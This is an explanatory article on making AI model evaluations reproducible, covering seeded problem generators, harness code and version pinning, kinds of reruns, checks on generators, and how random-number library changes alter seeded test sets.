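# Reproducing AI model evaluations with seeded test problems and published harness code

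## What it means to rerun an evaluation

In an evaluation of an AI model, a program sends the model a set of problems, collects the answers and turns them into a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one. Anyone who doubts a score has to rerun some part of the test, and how much they can check depends on what the original evaluators kept and published. Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge" in early 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency.

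Evaluators can make an evaluation much easier to rerun in two ways. They can generate the problems with a program that starts from a known number, so that anyone with the program and the number gets the same problems. They can also put the code that runs the test in a public repository and name the exact version they used.

### From seed to score

An arithmetic test can be built from a template, which is a problem with blanks, such as "A warehouse holds __ crates with __ lamps in each. How many lamps is that?" A program called a problem generator fills the blanks and works out the correct answer. Each finished problem is an instance of the template. The problem generator gets its numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the problem seed, into a fixed sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps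 the remainder after division by 16. Problem seed 4 gives 7, 6, 1, 8, so it always produces a problem with 7 crates of 6 lamps and a correct answer of 42. Problem seed 5 gives 12, 15, 14, 9, so it always produces a problem with 12 crates of 15 lamps.

The evaluation harness is the code that sends the problems to the model, collects the answers and scores them. For example, it might add "Reply with a number only" to a problem whose answer is 42 and get back "There are 42 lamps." A scorer that requires an exact match with "42" marks this wrong, while one that looks for the last number in the reply marks it right. The harness also writes the transcript, a record of everything sent to the model and everything it returned in one run. Some tests give the model a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. In that case, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*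 points out, the score measures the model and the scaffold together.

A second seed, the sampling seed, is used when the model writes its answer. For each next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a list of probabilities, and the software around it normally uses them to draw one token at random. The sampling seed is the starting number for those draws. Changing it can change how the model answers a question even when the problem seed, and therefore the question, stays the same. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026), a study of memory in web tasks, records a sampling seed of 0 for every run, which documents the request the researchers meant to send, but it does not claim that a repeat elsewhere would match bit for bit.

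To run the same code each time, evaluators use version control, which saves successive versions of a project. Each saved version has a commit hash, an identifier computed from its content and history. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) used the Brain-Score software at commit 6650678 to compare language models with recordings of brain activity, and anyone can retrieve that version today.

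In a manual probe, someone types the lamp question into a chat window, reads the reply and forms an opinion, without using any of this machinery. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) reports that many practitioners trust such "vibes tests" as much as benchmarks or more. But unless the person saves the exchange, nobody can repeat or inspect it.

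Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the chain as a nested function:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of problems, P the step that turns them into prompts, I the procedure for getting answers from the model m, E the extraction and marking of those answers, and A the rule that combines the marks into a score S. In a seeded test, a generator G produces D from a problem seed s, so D = G(s). The score depends on all of these stages as well as on m. Berriche and colleagues ran eight cybersecurity benchmarks on 10 models and found 15 recurring faults in the benchmarks, with at least two at each of the five stages.

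An outsider who wants to retrace the chain needs something at every link:

| Link | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Problem seed | The number, and evidence that the generator used it |
| Generator | The code at a commit hash, with library versions |
| Problems | The finished problems and answers, or a hash of the file |
| Prompts | The exact text, including instructions and chat formatting |
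| Model | Version and provider, or the weights themselves; settings such as temperature, token limit, stop sequences and sampling seed |
| Outputs | Complete transcripts |
| Scorer | The rules for finding and marking an answer; for a judge model (a language model that grades), its version, prompt and verdicts |
| Score | The averaging rule, and the treatment of missing or unreadable answers |

Much of this is now official advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep full logs with the model version, provider, commit hash and all relevant settings, because the logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret later.

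The first row requires evidence because a harness can record a seed without using it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), a study of tools that search code for leaked passwords, reports that its own harness wrote a fixed seed into its output but never passed it to the random number generator. A second run gave different rates and found three fragile detection rules rather than five. The researchers added the missing call, ran the harness twice more and compared every field before they trusted the seed.

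*SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for measuring methods of machine-checked software work, pins the commits, the toolchain versions, the seed, and every prompt and checker in a single file. The record can't include a hash of the model, because the agent was Claude Code on an ordinary consumer subscription and outsiders can't compute a hash of the model behind it.

### Reproducibility and replicability

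The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes a large share of computer science research, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts, input data or raw results. Reproducibility means that a different team can obtain the same result with the authors' artifacts, while replicability means that a different team can obtain it with artifacts "which they develop completely independently". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms to match usage in other sciences, so a "replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

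The longer form of the reproducibility definition also requires the same measuring system and the same operating conditions, which is a problem for evaluations of hosted commercial models. The evaluators can share their problems, harness and transcripts, but not the model, which they could only access by sending it requests. The company may have since changed the weights, hardware or serving software, and an outsider who queries a model by name cannot tell a silent revision from ordinary variation in its answers. Sarkar (2026) acknowledges this limitation of his own study in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* Rerunning an evaluation on such a model does not clearly meet the conditions for reproduction, and it is not replication either, because the second team is using the first team's problems and code.

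Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) ran into this gap in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, when they tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models. They could not fully reproduce any of them. Because the models had changed and the replication packages were imperfect, their work fit neither definition, and they used the two words interchangeably. A model with downloadable weights is easier to handle because the weights can be archived with everything else.

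### Four kinds of repetition

Reruns differ in which parts of the original evaluation they reuse and which they redo. Most fall into four kinds.

Rescoring means recomputing the results from stored outputs without calling the model again, so only E and A run a second time. Rescoring can show that the published number follows from the published answers. It can also isolate the effect of a marking rule, because if someone applies a different rule to the same outputs, the whole change in the score comes from the rule. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, changing the extraction method shifted one model's score by 79.7 percentage points, although the median shift among the affected models was 1.3 points. If a judge model does the marking, adding up its stored verdicts is exact, but running the judge again adds randomness.

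Rescoring can answer questions that the original study did not address. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs from a test of whether models give the same answer twice, and could later check them for correctness without sending new requests. The provider withdrew four of his eight models within ten weeks, and after that he could not have rerun the full test. Sometimes rescoring is the only option from the day of publication. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) includes outputs from GPT-6 Astra but not the model snapshot or decoding settings, so any later analysis must treat those outputs as fixed. Rescoring cannot show that the model would give the same answers again.

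Rerunning an evaluation means running the model on the same problems again and scoring its new answers. How much a single rerun proves depends on how much the score varies when the same evaluation is repeated. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) measured this with 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark, on the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the 76.8% had been published, a reader could have rerun the evaluation once and got 57.9% without either result being mistaken. Part of the spread came from the scorer, which wrote new marking criteria for each run. A single rerun can catch a gross mistake, but measuring the spread takes several, and even those reveal little about how the model would do on problems outside the 95.

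The rerunner should also confirm that the problems are the same. For *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and repository for evaluation results, researchers reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from the public suite HELM and compared the scores with the official records. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected entirely different examples because the row order had changed somewhere in the data-processing software.

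A fresh-seed rerun keeps the generator and changes the seed s, so the model faces new instances. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two uncertainties: how much the score would change if the model answered the same questions again, and how much it would change if someone drew new questions from the same distribution. Evaluators with a fixed question set can only estimate the second, usually by resampling the questions they have, but a generator lets them draw new questions and see how the score changes. If the score holds up, it did not depend on a lucky set of numbers or on the model having seen the published instances in training. A fresh-seed rerun does not check the generator itself, because code that computes the wrong answer for a template will do so under every seed. Because the problems differ, the scores may not match exactly.

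In an independent rebuild, another team writes its own generator and harness from the published description. This comes closest to what ACM calls replicability, though both teams still test the same model. Agreement is strong evidence that the result does not depend on a quirk of one codebase. Disagreement is common and hard to interpret. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, which gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Such differences can arise without a bug, because a prose description leaves many choices open. On the science test ARC-Easy, Biderman and colleagues measured 72.4% for the model GPT-NeoX-20B with one common style of prompt and 26.5% with another, so a team that guessed the wrong style would have reported a failed replication.

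Researchers sometimes state which of these repetitions their release supports. Parra's study describes three levels. First, anyone can recompute every reported statistic from the released results in minutes on an ordinary processor. Second, a reader with a graphics processor and the brain data can use the scripts to regenerate those results from the trained models. Third, a reader can retrain the models from the public text collection, which takes 10 to 11 hours per model for comparable runs, though the outcome will not be bit-identical across devices. The second level is possible for only five of the 25 models in the main comparison. That comparison used five models for each of five kinds of training text, with training seeds 42 to 46, and Parra published only the models with seed 42. (A training seed governs randomness while a model learns, and is different from a problem seed or a sampling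 seed.) For the other 20 models, an outsider must rely on the stored results or retrain.

Someone rerunning an evaluation of hosted models cannot retrain the models. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) therefore supports only two kinds of rerun. Readers can recompute the results exactly, offline, from the released records, with a script that makes 163 consistency checks. They can also collect new data from the hosted engines, which may have changed since the original run.

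### A flawed test can repeat perfectly

Validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, is a separate requirement from reproducibility. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An error in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, shows that a score can be reproducible and still wrong. The benchmark's harness cut off every answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break fell inside the reasoning, so the harness collected empty answers. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed the reasoning before marking, the score rose by 85.9 percentage points. Rescoring the original outputs would have given the same wrong score, because they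 were empty. Rerunning the harness on the same questions or new ones would have produced more empty answers. An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the fault, unless the second team had copied the cut-off rule. Reading the transcripts for ten minutes would probably have exposed it too. Anthropic advises people who build tests for agents to treat a 0% success rate over many attempts as a sign of a broken task more often than of an incapable model.

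A model can be more consistent between runs than another and still miss more of what it was asked to find. Sarkar repeatedly asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, many of which the prompt already marked. Mistral-large-3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller ministral-3, with an average overlap between runs of 0.80 against 0.77, but it recovered only 84% of the marked items, while ministral-3 recovered 94%.

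## How a seed becomes a set of test problems

A problem generator initialises its pseudorandom number generator with the problem seed, draws the values a problem needs and rejects combinations that would make a bad problem. It then fills in the template, computes the answer from the same values and stores the finished instance.

### A generator worked by hand

Consider the template "A shop has __ boxes with __ pencils in each, and __ of the pencils are broken. How many good pencils are there?" The shop may hold at most 100 pencils, so the generator has to reject some draws. It takes its numbers from the same rule as the lamp problem, written x → (5x + 3) mod 16, where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 produces this instance:

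| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initialise | x = seed | 7 |
| Draw | Apply the rule three times | 6, 1, 8 |
| | Boxes = 2 + (6 mod 8) | 8 |
| | Pencils per box = 10 + (1 mod 11) | 11 |
| | Broken pencils = 1 + (8 mod 9) | 9 |
| Reject or keep | 8 × 11 = 88, within the limit of 100 | Keep |
| Fill | Write 8, 11 and 9 into the blanks | The question |
| Answer | 8 × 11 − 9 | 79 |
| Store | Save the seed, values, question and answer | One instance |

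The first three numbers from seed 4 are 7, 6 and 1, which give 9 boxes of 16 pencils, or 144 in all. That total is outside the limit, so the generator rejects the numbers and draws the next three, 8, 11 and 10. These give 2 boxes of 10 pencils with 2 broken, so the answer is 18. Anyone who starts from seed 4 will get the same rejection and the same final problem.

The toy sequence can start from only 16 seeds. Four of them break the limit on the first draw, and after redrawing, each produces the same problem as another seed. The 16 seeds therefore yield just 12 different problems, although the blanks could take 792 combinations of values before the limit applies. None of the 12 has 9 boxes, even though 9 boxes of 10 pencils would be allowed. Real generators use far longer sequences but can still produce duplicates, and their rejection rules also make some kinds of problem rarer than one would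 expect from the template.

### Templates and the ranges of their values

One way to make a template is to start with an existing question and mark the parts that can change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number and wrote down the conditions that the values had to meet. These conditions often required divisibility, so that the answer would be a whole number. They kept the ranges close to those in the original questions because they wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. They drew 50 questions from each template, which gave them 50 versions of the 100-question test, or 5,000 questions in total. Each model's score varied from version to version.

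*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to engineering, with 150 templates that experts wrote from textbooks and handbooks. In one, the solver calculates the peak flow of stormwater off a piece of land with the formula Q = C × i × A / 360, where C is a runoff coefficient that depends on land use, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and A is the area in hectares. The code draws C, then A, then i from a range that depends on C and A. The lower end of that range is 25 or 43.2/(C × A), whichever is larger, which keeps the flow at about 0.12 cubic metres per second or more. This way, the code doesn't draw rainfall values that it would have to reject. For 2 hectares with C = 0.30, i must lie between 72 and 90.

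Other templates do redraw. The one for a liquid film running down a surface redraws until the film's Reynolds number, which indicates how smooth the flow is, is below 1,500 and its top speed is below 10 metres per second.

A draw can also change what the solver has to do. In the runoff template, the first draw sets whether there are one or two land uses. If there are two, the solver has to calculate an area-weighted average C before using the formula. Gull and colleagues found two or more such paths to the answer in 92 of their 150 templates.

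### The inputs besides the seed

A seed alone rarely identifies a problem. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether AI agents follow a prescribed procedure when they use tools, and it identifies each instance by a template, a difficulty level and a seed. In one template, the agent gets a list of numbers from a tool, sends the even ones to a second tool and the odd ones to a third, and combines the results with a fourth. The difficulty level sets a structural feature, such as the length of a list or the number of times a loop repeats. At the lowest level with seed 2, the correct procedure never uses the tool for odd numbers, so the generator adds a rule against calling it.

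Elkoussy and Perez used 12 templates, five levels and two seeds (42 and 123), for a total of 120 combinations. They report six trials per combination and 360 runs per model in each setting, but six trials of 120 combinations would be 720 runs. Someone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to determine the number of trials.

Deveci, Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, test reasoning in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion. They write the generator as

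x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s)

where x is the instance, τ one of 12 tasks, ℓ one of 15 levels of structure and s the seed. The other two inputs, p and c, settle which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. For example, p determines whether the comparison looks only at the last uncertain step of each argument or at the weakest link anywhere in it. Both p and c have two options, so there are 720 combinations before the seed comes in.

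For each seed, this generator may build and discard several candidates. A candidate must have the structure the task requires, and PyArg, a program that works out which arguments defeat which, must confirm the intended outcome. In one task, the model labels claims as justified, overruled or undecided. The generator ensures that all three labels occur and limits how unevenly they are distributed, so that a model gains little by repeating the most common one.

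To build the benchmark, Deveci and colleagues scanned seeds for each of the 720 combinations until they had two accepted instances or reached a fixed search limit. They recorded the accepted seeds for the resulting 1,440 instances, along with statistics on the rejections. Without that record, an outsider would need to know the scan's starting seed and limit.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used seed 42 for all its experiments, with 1,000 problems per task variation for most models and 100 for proprietary ones. The published pseudocode uses a new random seed for every problem, so those seeds are presumably generated from 42.

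Seed 42 alone does not determine which problems a model gets, because the generator also fits their size to the model's output limit. If it estimates that a problem needs more than 85% of the limit, it cuts the size by a fifth, rounds down and checks again. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens per move, 8 disks need roughly 3,060 tokens and 10 disks need roughly 12,276. Two models with different limits may therefore get different puzzles from the same seed, so a rerun needs to use the original limits.

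### Computing the answer

If the generator computes the answer while it builds the problem, nobody has to solve the question afterward. In the runoff template, the code calculates Q once and writes the question and a worked solution from the same variables. The code also computes every intermediate value, so Gull and colleagues can check both a model's final answer and how much of the correct derivation its response contains.

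The same approach works for pictures. In *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026), each image shows a cloud of blue points and a red copy that the generator has shifted, rotated or resized. The generator draws the amount uniformly from a stated range, such as −45° to 45° for rotations. The change determines the answer, so no human has to label the images. For example, if the generator has shifted the red points to the right, the answer to "Which direction should the red points move?" is "left".

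Some problems have more than one correct answer. The N-Queens puzzle, for example, asks for a way to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and several arrangements may work. Srivastava and colleagues use a solver to list every valid arrangement and accept any of them. If the solver finds none, the generator skips the problem.

In half of ArgGYM's tasks, the model must change a set of arguments so that a particular claim wins or loses. The scorer applies the model's changes, recomputes the outcome with PyArg and checks whether the claim now has the required status, instead of comparing the response with a stored answer. The generator also records the smallest number of changes it found that would work, and the scorer fails any response that makes more than twice that many.

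### Storing instances and regenerating them

Benchmark builders can publish the test problems, what is needed to regenerate them, or both. Gazak and colleagues publish both. Their test set has 5,000 questions for each of the seeds 42, 43 and 44, and they state that the generator reproduces it byte for byte from the specification files and seeds. They tag each version of the generator and keep old versions installable, so someone checking a result from version 0.3.3 can still use that version.

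Even the right version of the generator may not reproduce a test set exactly. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark that generates whole repositories of scientific data with questions about them, notes that byte-for-byte regeneration also depends on library versions and hardware, so its code fixes the library versions and records the exact graphics hardware. Keeping the finished files guards against the same seed giving different numbers under newer software. Deveci and colleagues store everything the scorer needs with each instance, so an outsider can rescore responses without running the generator.

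Publishing a seed before testing would let a developer generate the test and train on it. Gull and colleagues kept their seed private and published SHA-256 hashes of the seed and of every instance. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if the content does. They promise to release the seed when the paper is published, so that anyone can regenerate the test and confirm that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results. The seed is 128 bits long, which is too long to guess. If it were a small number such as 42, someone who had the templates could find it by trying numbers until the hashes matched.

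The final selection depended on both the private seed and how Gull and colleagues filtered the draws. They took the first 100 draws from each template, 15,000 in all, and removed 549 repeated questions, 35 instances in which a value in the solution fell exactly halfway between two rounded values, and one question that they had already used to test the scorer. They then grouped each template's remaining draws by solution path and form of answer, and took 15 by rotating through the groups, which gave 2,250 questions in total. An outsider who had the right seed but took the first 15 draws from each template would get a different test.

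### How builders check a generator

A template's mistakes recur under every seed, so builders have to check the template itself. If it comes from an existing question, they can put the original values back in and check that they give the original answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues automated this check. They also automatically checked that the original values met all the template's conditions and that none of those values remained in the template as fixed text.

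*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides a generator for each of the 400 training puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the grid contains three pink rectangles, some with holes, and the rule is to add a green border to each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. The generator for this puzzle picks random sizes and positions for the rectangles and starts again if any overlap. Moffitt also wrote a function for each puzzle that reproduces all the original examples from values he worked out by hand.

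This check guards against a generator that is too narrow. If the generator could only produce solid rectangles, a program that ignored holes would pass every test. But the function supplies the sizes and positions itself instead of choosing them at random. It therefore confirms that the generator's code can produce the original puzzles, but doesn't show that random choices would ever produce anything like them.

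Another check is to run independent solver programs on the generated problems. Two earlier ARC projects, BARC and RE-ARC, had written programs that solve the puzzles. Moffitt ran both sets on his examples, and they succeeded on every puzzle they covered, 108 for BARC and 400 for RE-ARC. They did much worse on each other's examples:

| Solver programs | Source of the examples | Puzzles passed |
|---|---|---|
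| BARC | ARC-GEN | 108 of 108 |
| BARC | RE-ARC | 4 of 108 |
| RE-ARC | ARC-GEN | 400 of 400 |
| RE-ARC | BARC | 65 of 400 |

The low numbers reflect more than errors. RE-ARC deliberately varies features that the original puzzles keep fixed, such as the number of rectangles, and BARC's programs rely on those features. BARC has examples for only 108 of the 400 puzzles, so 65 passes is about 60% of the puzzles that RE-ARC's programs could have passed. A perfect score is also limited evidence, because it is easier to get with a generator that produces only easy cases. Moffitt's results are convincing because the solver programs test the answers and the original examples test the range.

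A solver is a weaker check if it shares code with the generator. Deveci and colleagues first ran the stored answers for all 1,440 instances back through PyArg, and every one passed. But PyArg had helped produce those answers, so this check could have missed mistakes in PyArg itself. They then repeated 11,400 evaluations with Arg2P, a separately written program, which gave every claim the same status. The one difference they found was that PyArg merges two rules with the same content, while Arg2P keeps them separate. Of the 625 model responses this might have affected, three changed from wrong to right.

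Programs can also test a template under many seeds. Gull and colleagues ran each of their templates with 500 seeds, checking that a second run gave the same text and that every printed calculation was correct. Three language models then reviewed the code and some sample problems. After revisions, 147 of the 150 templates passed this screen. Human experts then reviewed those 147, and a majority rejected 15 of them.

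Those experts worked in groups of three, with one group for each branch of engineering. For every template, each expert solved one problem by hand before seeing the generated solution. To test the experts, Gull and colleagues mixed in four faulty templates per branch, and every expert rejected all four. The planted faults all produced wrong numbers, through errors such as a bad constant or a flipped sign, so this result is weak evidence that the experts would also catch an ambiguous question.

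The experts needed six rounds of review to approve every template unanimously. In the fifth round, one of them rejected a problem about compressing organic compounds at temperatures where the compounds would break down, an error that recomputing the arithmetic would not have revealed. Mirzadeh and colleagues did a lighter manual review, reading 10 random samples from each template.

Models' answers can reveal faulty questions that earlier checks missed. After testing all their models, Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Anthropic advises suspecting the task when an agent never succeeds, for the same reason. Two is a low threshold for a study of more than 20 models, though, and a faulty question could escape review if two models happened to make the same mistake as the template. The method can also raise scores, because it finds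 errors that count against the models but misses those in their favour.

### What a generator cannot supply

A generator can only pose problems whose answers a program can compute or check. Gull and colleagues say their problems resemble exam questions for this reason, and they leave open-ended design to future work. A program could fill in a template such as "Design a footbridge for a river __ metres wide", but it could not produce a correct answer. Human experts or a judge model would have to score the designs.

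Problems with computable answers can still be hard to solve. For ARC, Moffitt found that writing a generator was usually easier than writing a solver, because the generator can create the finished grid first and then hide parts of it. But making the answer computable can also make a problem much less realistic. Elkoussy and Perez wanted to imitate tasks such as checking records one at a time, but their tools have names like "tool_a" and do fixed arithmetic on whole numbers. Gazak and colleagues warn against using their coloured dots as a measure of general spatial reasoning.

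Drawing more instances does not add new kinds of problem. ENGTRACE's 2,250 questions include 61 pairs with the same wording and numbers within 5% of each other. Gull and colleagues therefore base their error margins on the 150 templates rather than the questions. They also reworded 275 questions to test whether the fixed phrasing mattered, and found no significant change in any model's score. The reworded questions kept the same numbers and structure, so this test covers only the wording. Moffitt expects that people will have to write an entirely new class of generators for ARC's successor, ARC-AGI-2, which puts more weight on combining rules and on context.

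Researchers often cite the size of a generator's problem space as a defence against models that have memorised the test. Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and seeds for every task. This is a count of inputs, and different inputs can produce the same problem, as the 16 seeds of the pencil generator did. Some tasks do have an enormous number of distinct problems. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ different lists of eight integers between −1,000 and 1,000.

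An unlimited supply of new problems prevents a model from recalling a particular one, but a developer can still use a public generator to train the model on problems of the same kind. Deveci and colleagues did this openly with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and its success rate on problems it had not seen rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Some of the gain came on tasks and levels absent from the training, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. However, it improved on only some outside benchmarks.

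Gazak and colleagues used seed 100 for training and seeds 42 to 44 for testing, so the training and test images came from separate draws. After training, open models that had scored close to chance did about as well as the leading commercial ones. But a model trained only on images with an ordinary x–y grid got no better at the same kinds of question on a circular grid.

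## Why the same seed can give different problems

The problems generated from a seed also depend on the code that turns random numbers into values, the order in which the generator uses those numbers, and the generator's other inputs. If any of these changes, the generator usually still runs without an error and produces a plausible test, so an outsider who gets a different score may blame the model.

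### What the software libraries guarantee

The pencil generator uses a one-line rule that anyone can copy, but real generators usually call a library, which its developers can change. The documentation for Python's standard *random* module guarantees only two things across versions. The function random(), which returns a fraction between 0 and 1, will keep producing the same sequence from the same seed. And if the developers add a new way of turning a seed into a starting state, they will also offer one compatible with the old. They may change most of the other functions, including those that pick whole numbers.

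Python 3.2 changed the function behind randint(), which picks a whole number from a range. The old method multiplied a fraction by the size of the range and rounded down, which could make some numbers slightly more likely than others. The bias is larger in the toy sequence, whose draws run only from 0 to 15. To get a digit from 0 to 9, the old method would multiply each draw by 10/16 and round down, so six of the digits would each come from two possible draws and the other four from only one. A fairer method keeps any draw below 10 and replaces the rest with new draws. From seed 7, the sequence is 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, so the first four digits are 3, 0, 5, 6 with the old method and 6, 1, 8, 5 with the fairer one.

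For the same reason, one seed gives different results from randint() in Python 2.7 and Python 3.5. When a user reported this in *random.seed version=1 behavior*, Hettinger (2017) closed the report as "not a bug" because the guarantee covers only the seeding and random(). A builder who wants whole numbers that stay the same after an upgrade can compute them from random() and accept the old unevenness, which is about one part in 10¹⁵ for a range of 10.

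Even within one Python version, tidying the code can change the problems. For example, replacing repeated calls to choice(), which picks one item from a list, with a single call to choices(), which picks several, typically gives a different sequence from the same seed.

In November 2008, after a user asked how to be sure of reproducing a publication's simulations years later, the developers of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, promised that every random function would keep giving the same output for a given seed in future versions. *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy* (Kern, 2018) explains why they gave this up. The promise prevented them from adopting faster and more accurate methods, and many of the volunteers who had offered those methods left. They also could not always keep the promise. One function relied on a separate linear algebra library and could return completely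 different numbers if someone built NumPy with another version of that library. Others used an integer type whose size varies between platforms, so a number could overflow on one computer but not on another, changing every later draw.

NumPy has two interfaces for generating random numbers. The developers have frozen the older one, RandomState, and no longer fix even its bugs. They can still change the newer one, Generator, to make it faster or to fix a mistake. Generator uses a different method for drawing from a normal distribution (the bell curve), so it cannot reproduce RandomState's exact normal draws, according to NumPy's *What's New or Different*.

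Under NumPy's *Compatibility policy*, a Generator should give the same numbers if all of these stay the same:

- the seed and the BitGenerator, which is the algorithm that supplies the raw random numbers
- the sequence of function calls and their arguments, including how many numbers each call requests
- the build of NumPy
- the software environment
- the machine

The machine matters because processors can handle fractions differently, and in rare cases a tiny difference affects the rest of the sequence. This applies to the frozen RandomState too. The number of values per call matters because NumPy's developers reserve the right to use different methods for large and small requests, though they rarely do. They may also change the default BitGenerator, so a builder should choose one by name.

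Other languages have similar policies. In the Julia forum thread *Random numbers, with MersenneTwister, not stable across major releases*, a user found that seed 42 gave different numbers in versions 1.10.2 and 1.11.1. Other users replied that Julia does not guarantee the same sequence across versions and suggested a separate package that does.

### How one extra draw changes a test

Suppose the builder of the pencil generator adds a randomly chosen name for the shopkeeper and draws it before the numbers. With seed 7, the name takes the first draw, 6, so the numbers come from 1, 8 and 11 instead of 6, 1 and 8. The shop now has 3 boxes of 18 pencils with 3 broken, and the answer changes from 79 to 51.

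If several problems draw from the same random sequence, changing one can also change the problems after it. Suppose seed 7 starts a test of three problems. Adding a name to only the first uses one extra draw, so the second and third each start one draw later. The third problem's new numbers give 9 boxes of 13 pencils, which exceeds the 100-pencil limit, so the generator has to draw again.

| Version of the test | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
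|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 94 | 78 |
| Name added to problem 1, one shared sequence | 51 | 56 | 23 |
| Name added to problem 1, a separate seed for each problem | 51 | 94 | 78 |

The last row uses seeds 7, 8 and 5, which produce the original three problems when each problem has its own seed. The extra draw then affects only the first problem.

Changing a rejection rule can also shift a shared sequence. If the shop could hold only 90 pencils, the generator would reject the original second problem, which has 5 boxes of 20 pencils, and the third problem would become the second.

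If the builder adds a name to every problem and the code draws it before the numbers, the numbers can change even when each problem has its own seed, because the extra draw shifts the random values they get. The builder can avoid this by drawing names and numbers from different random sequences, each with its own seed.

Some evaluation software derives such seeds automatically. MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility* explains that this library for testing AI agents computes each seed by applying the hash function SHA-256 to a main seed, the task's name, the repetition number and the component's name. With main seed 0, the first repetition of "task_1" gives 778051139 for the agent and 1348051591 for the environment. Each seed is independent of which others the program has computed, so evaluators can add or reorder tasks without changing the existing seeds. They can also keep one component's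 seed constant across repetitions while the others vary.

Derived seeds change if someone renames a task, and two problems can get the same seed by chance. MASEval's example of a custom version keeps 31 bits of the hash, which allows about 2.1 billion seeds. With 10,000 problems, the chance that at least two share a seed is about 2%. MASEval saves the derived seeds with the results, so an evaluator can check for duplicates.

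### Inputs that the seed does not control

Python's built-in function hash(), which turns an object into a whole number, normally gives a different number for the same text each time someone starts Python. A seed derived by hashing a problem's name therefore normally changes between sessions too. Flury (2018), in *Hashes in Python3.5 for tuples and frozensets*, hashed "Hello World" in two sessions and got −1010252950208276719 and −8267767374510285039.

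According to Python's *Command line and environment*, Python mixes a random value into the hashes of text so that attackers can't choose inputs that make its dictionaries very slow. The random value stays the same until the program ends, so a builder who generates a test twice in one session will see no difference. Setting the variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed number before starting Python makes the hashes repeatable.

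Python's seeding function used to have this weakness. In 2018, a user showed on Python's issue tracker that seeding with the pair ("a", 1) gave a different result in each new session. Seeding with text alone was safe because Python converted text with SHA-512, a stable function, and used hash() only for other objects. Python 3.11 and later do not accept pairs as seeds, so the old code now stops with an error.

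In *Energy Vision-Language-Action*, Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026) list the same weakness as a limitation of their own benchmark, which tests whether a model can plan the use of a home battery from an image, a few measurements and a written goal such as saving energy. They combined 439,203 stretches of household electricity data with three hidden conditions and five goals to make 6,588,045 instances. Parts of the generation code derive seeds from hash(), so two runs with the same settings may use different seeds. The paper doesn't report how many instances would change.

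Changing the seed could change this benchmark's correct answers as well as its questions. For each instance, the generator draws 64 possible battery plans at random and uses the one with the lowest cost as the correct answer, so a different seed at that step could give the same question a different correct answer.

The benchmark's code also chooses the wording of goals and alters some images using global random number generators, which different parts of a program share. An extra draw from one of these generators, anywhere in the program or in a library it calls, can shift the numbers the rest of the program gets, as the shopkeeper's name did.

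Saad Saoud and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained the same model design at three points in one long program without resetting the random number generators each time. The three average errors were 0.3829, 0.3856 and 0.3922. The largest gap, 0.0093, was almost four times the gap between the best and worst of the six image-processing networks they were comparing.

Randomised hashes can change the problems even if the generator never calls hash(). They affect the order in which Python goes through a set, an unordered collection, according to the documentation of mod_wsgi, a tool for running Python on web servers. If a generator turns a set of names into a list and the seed makes it draw the second one, that name may be Ada in one run and Ben in the next. Sorting the names first solves this.

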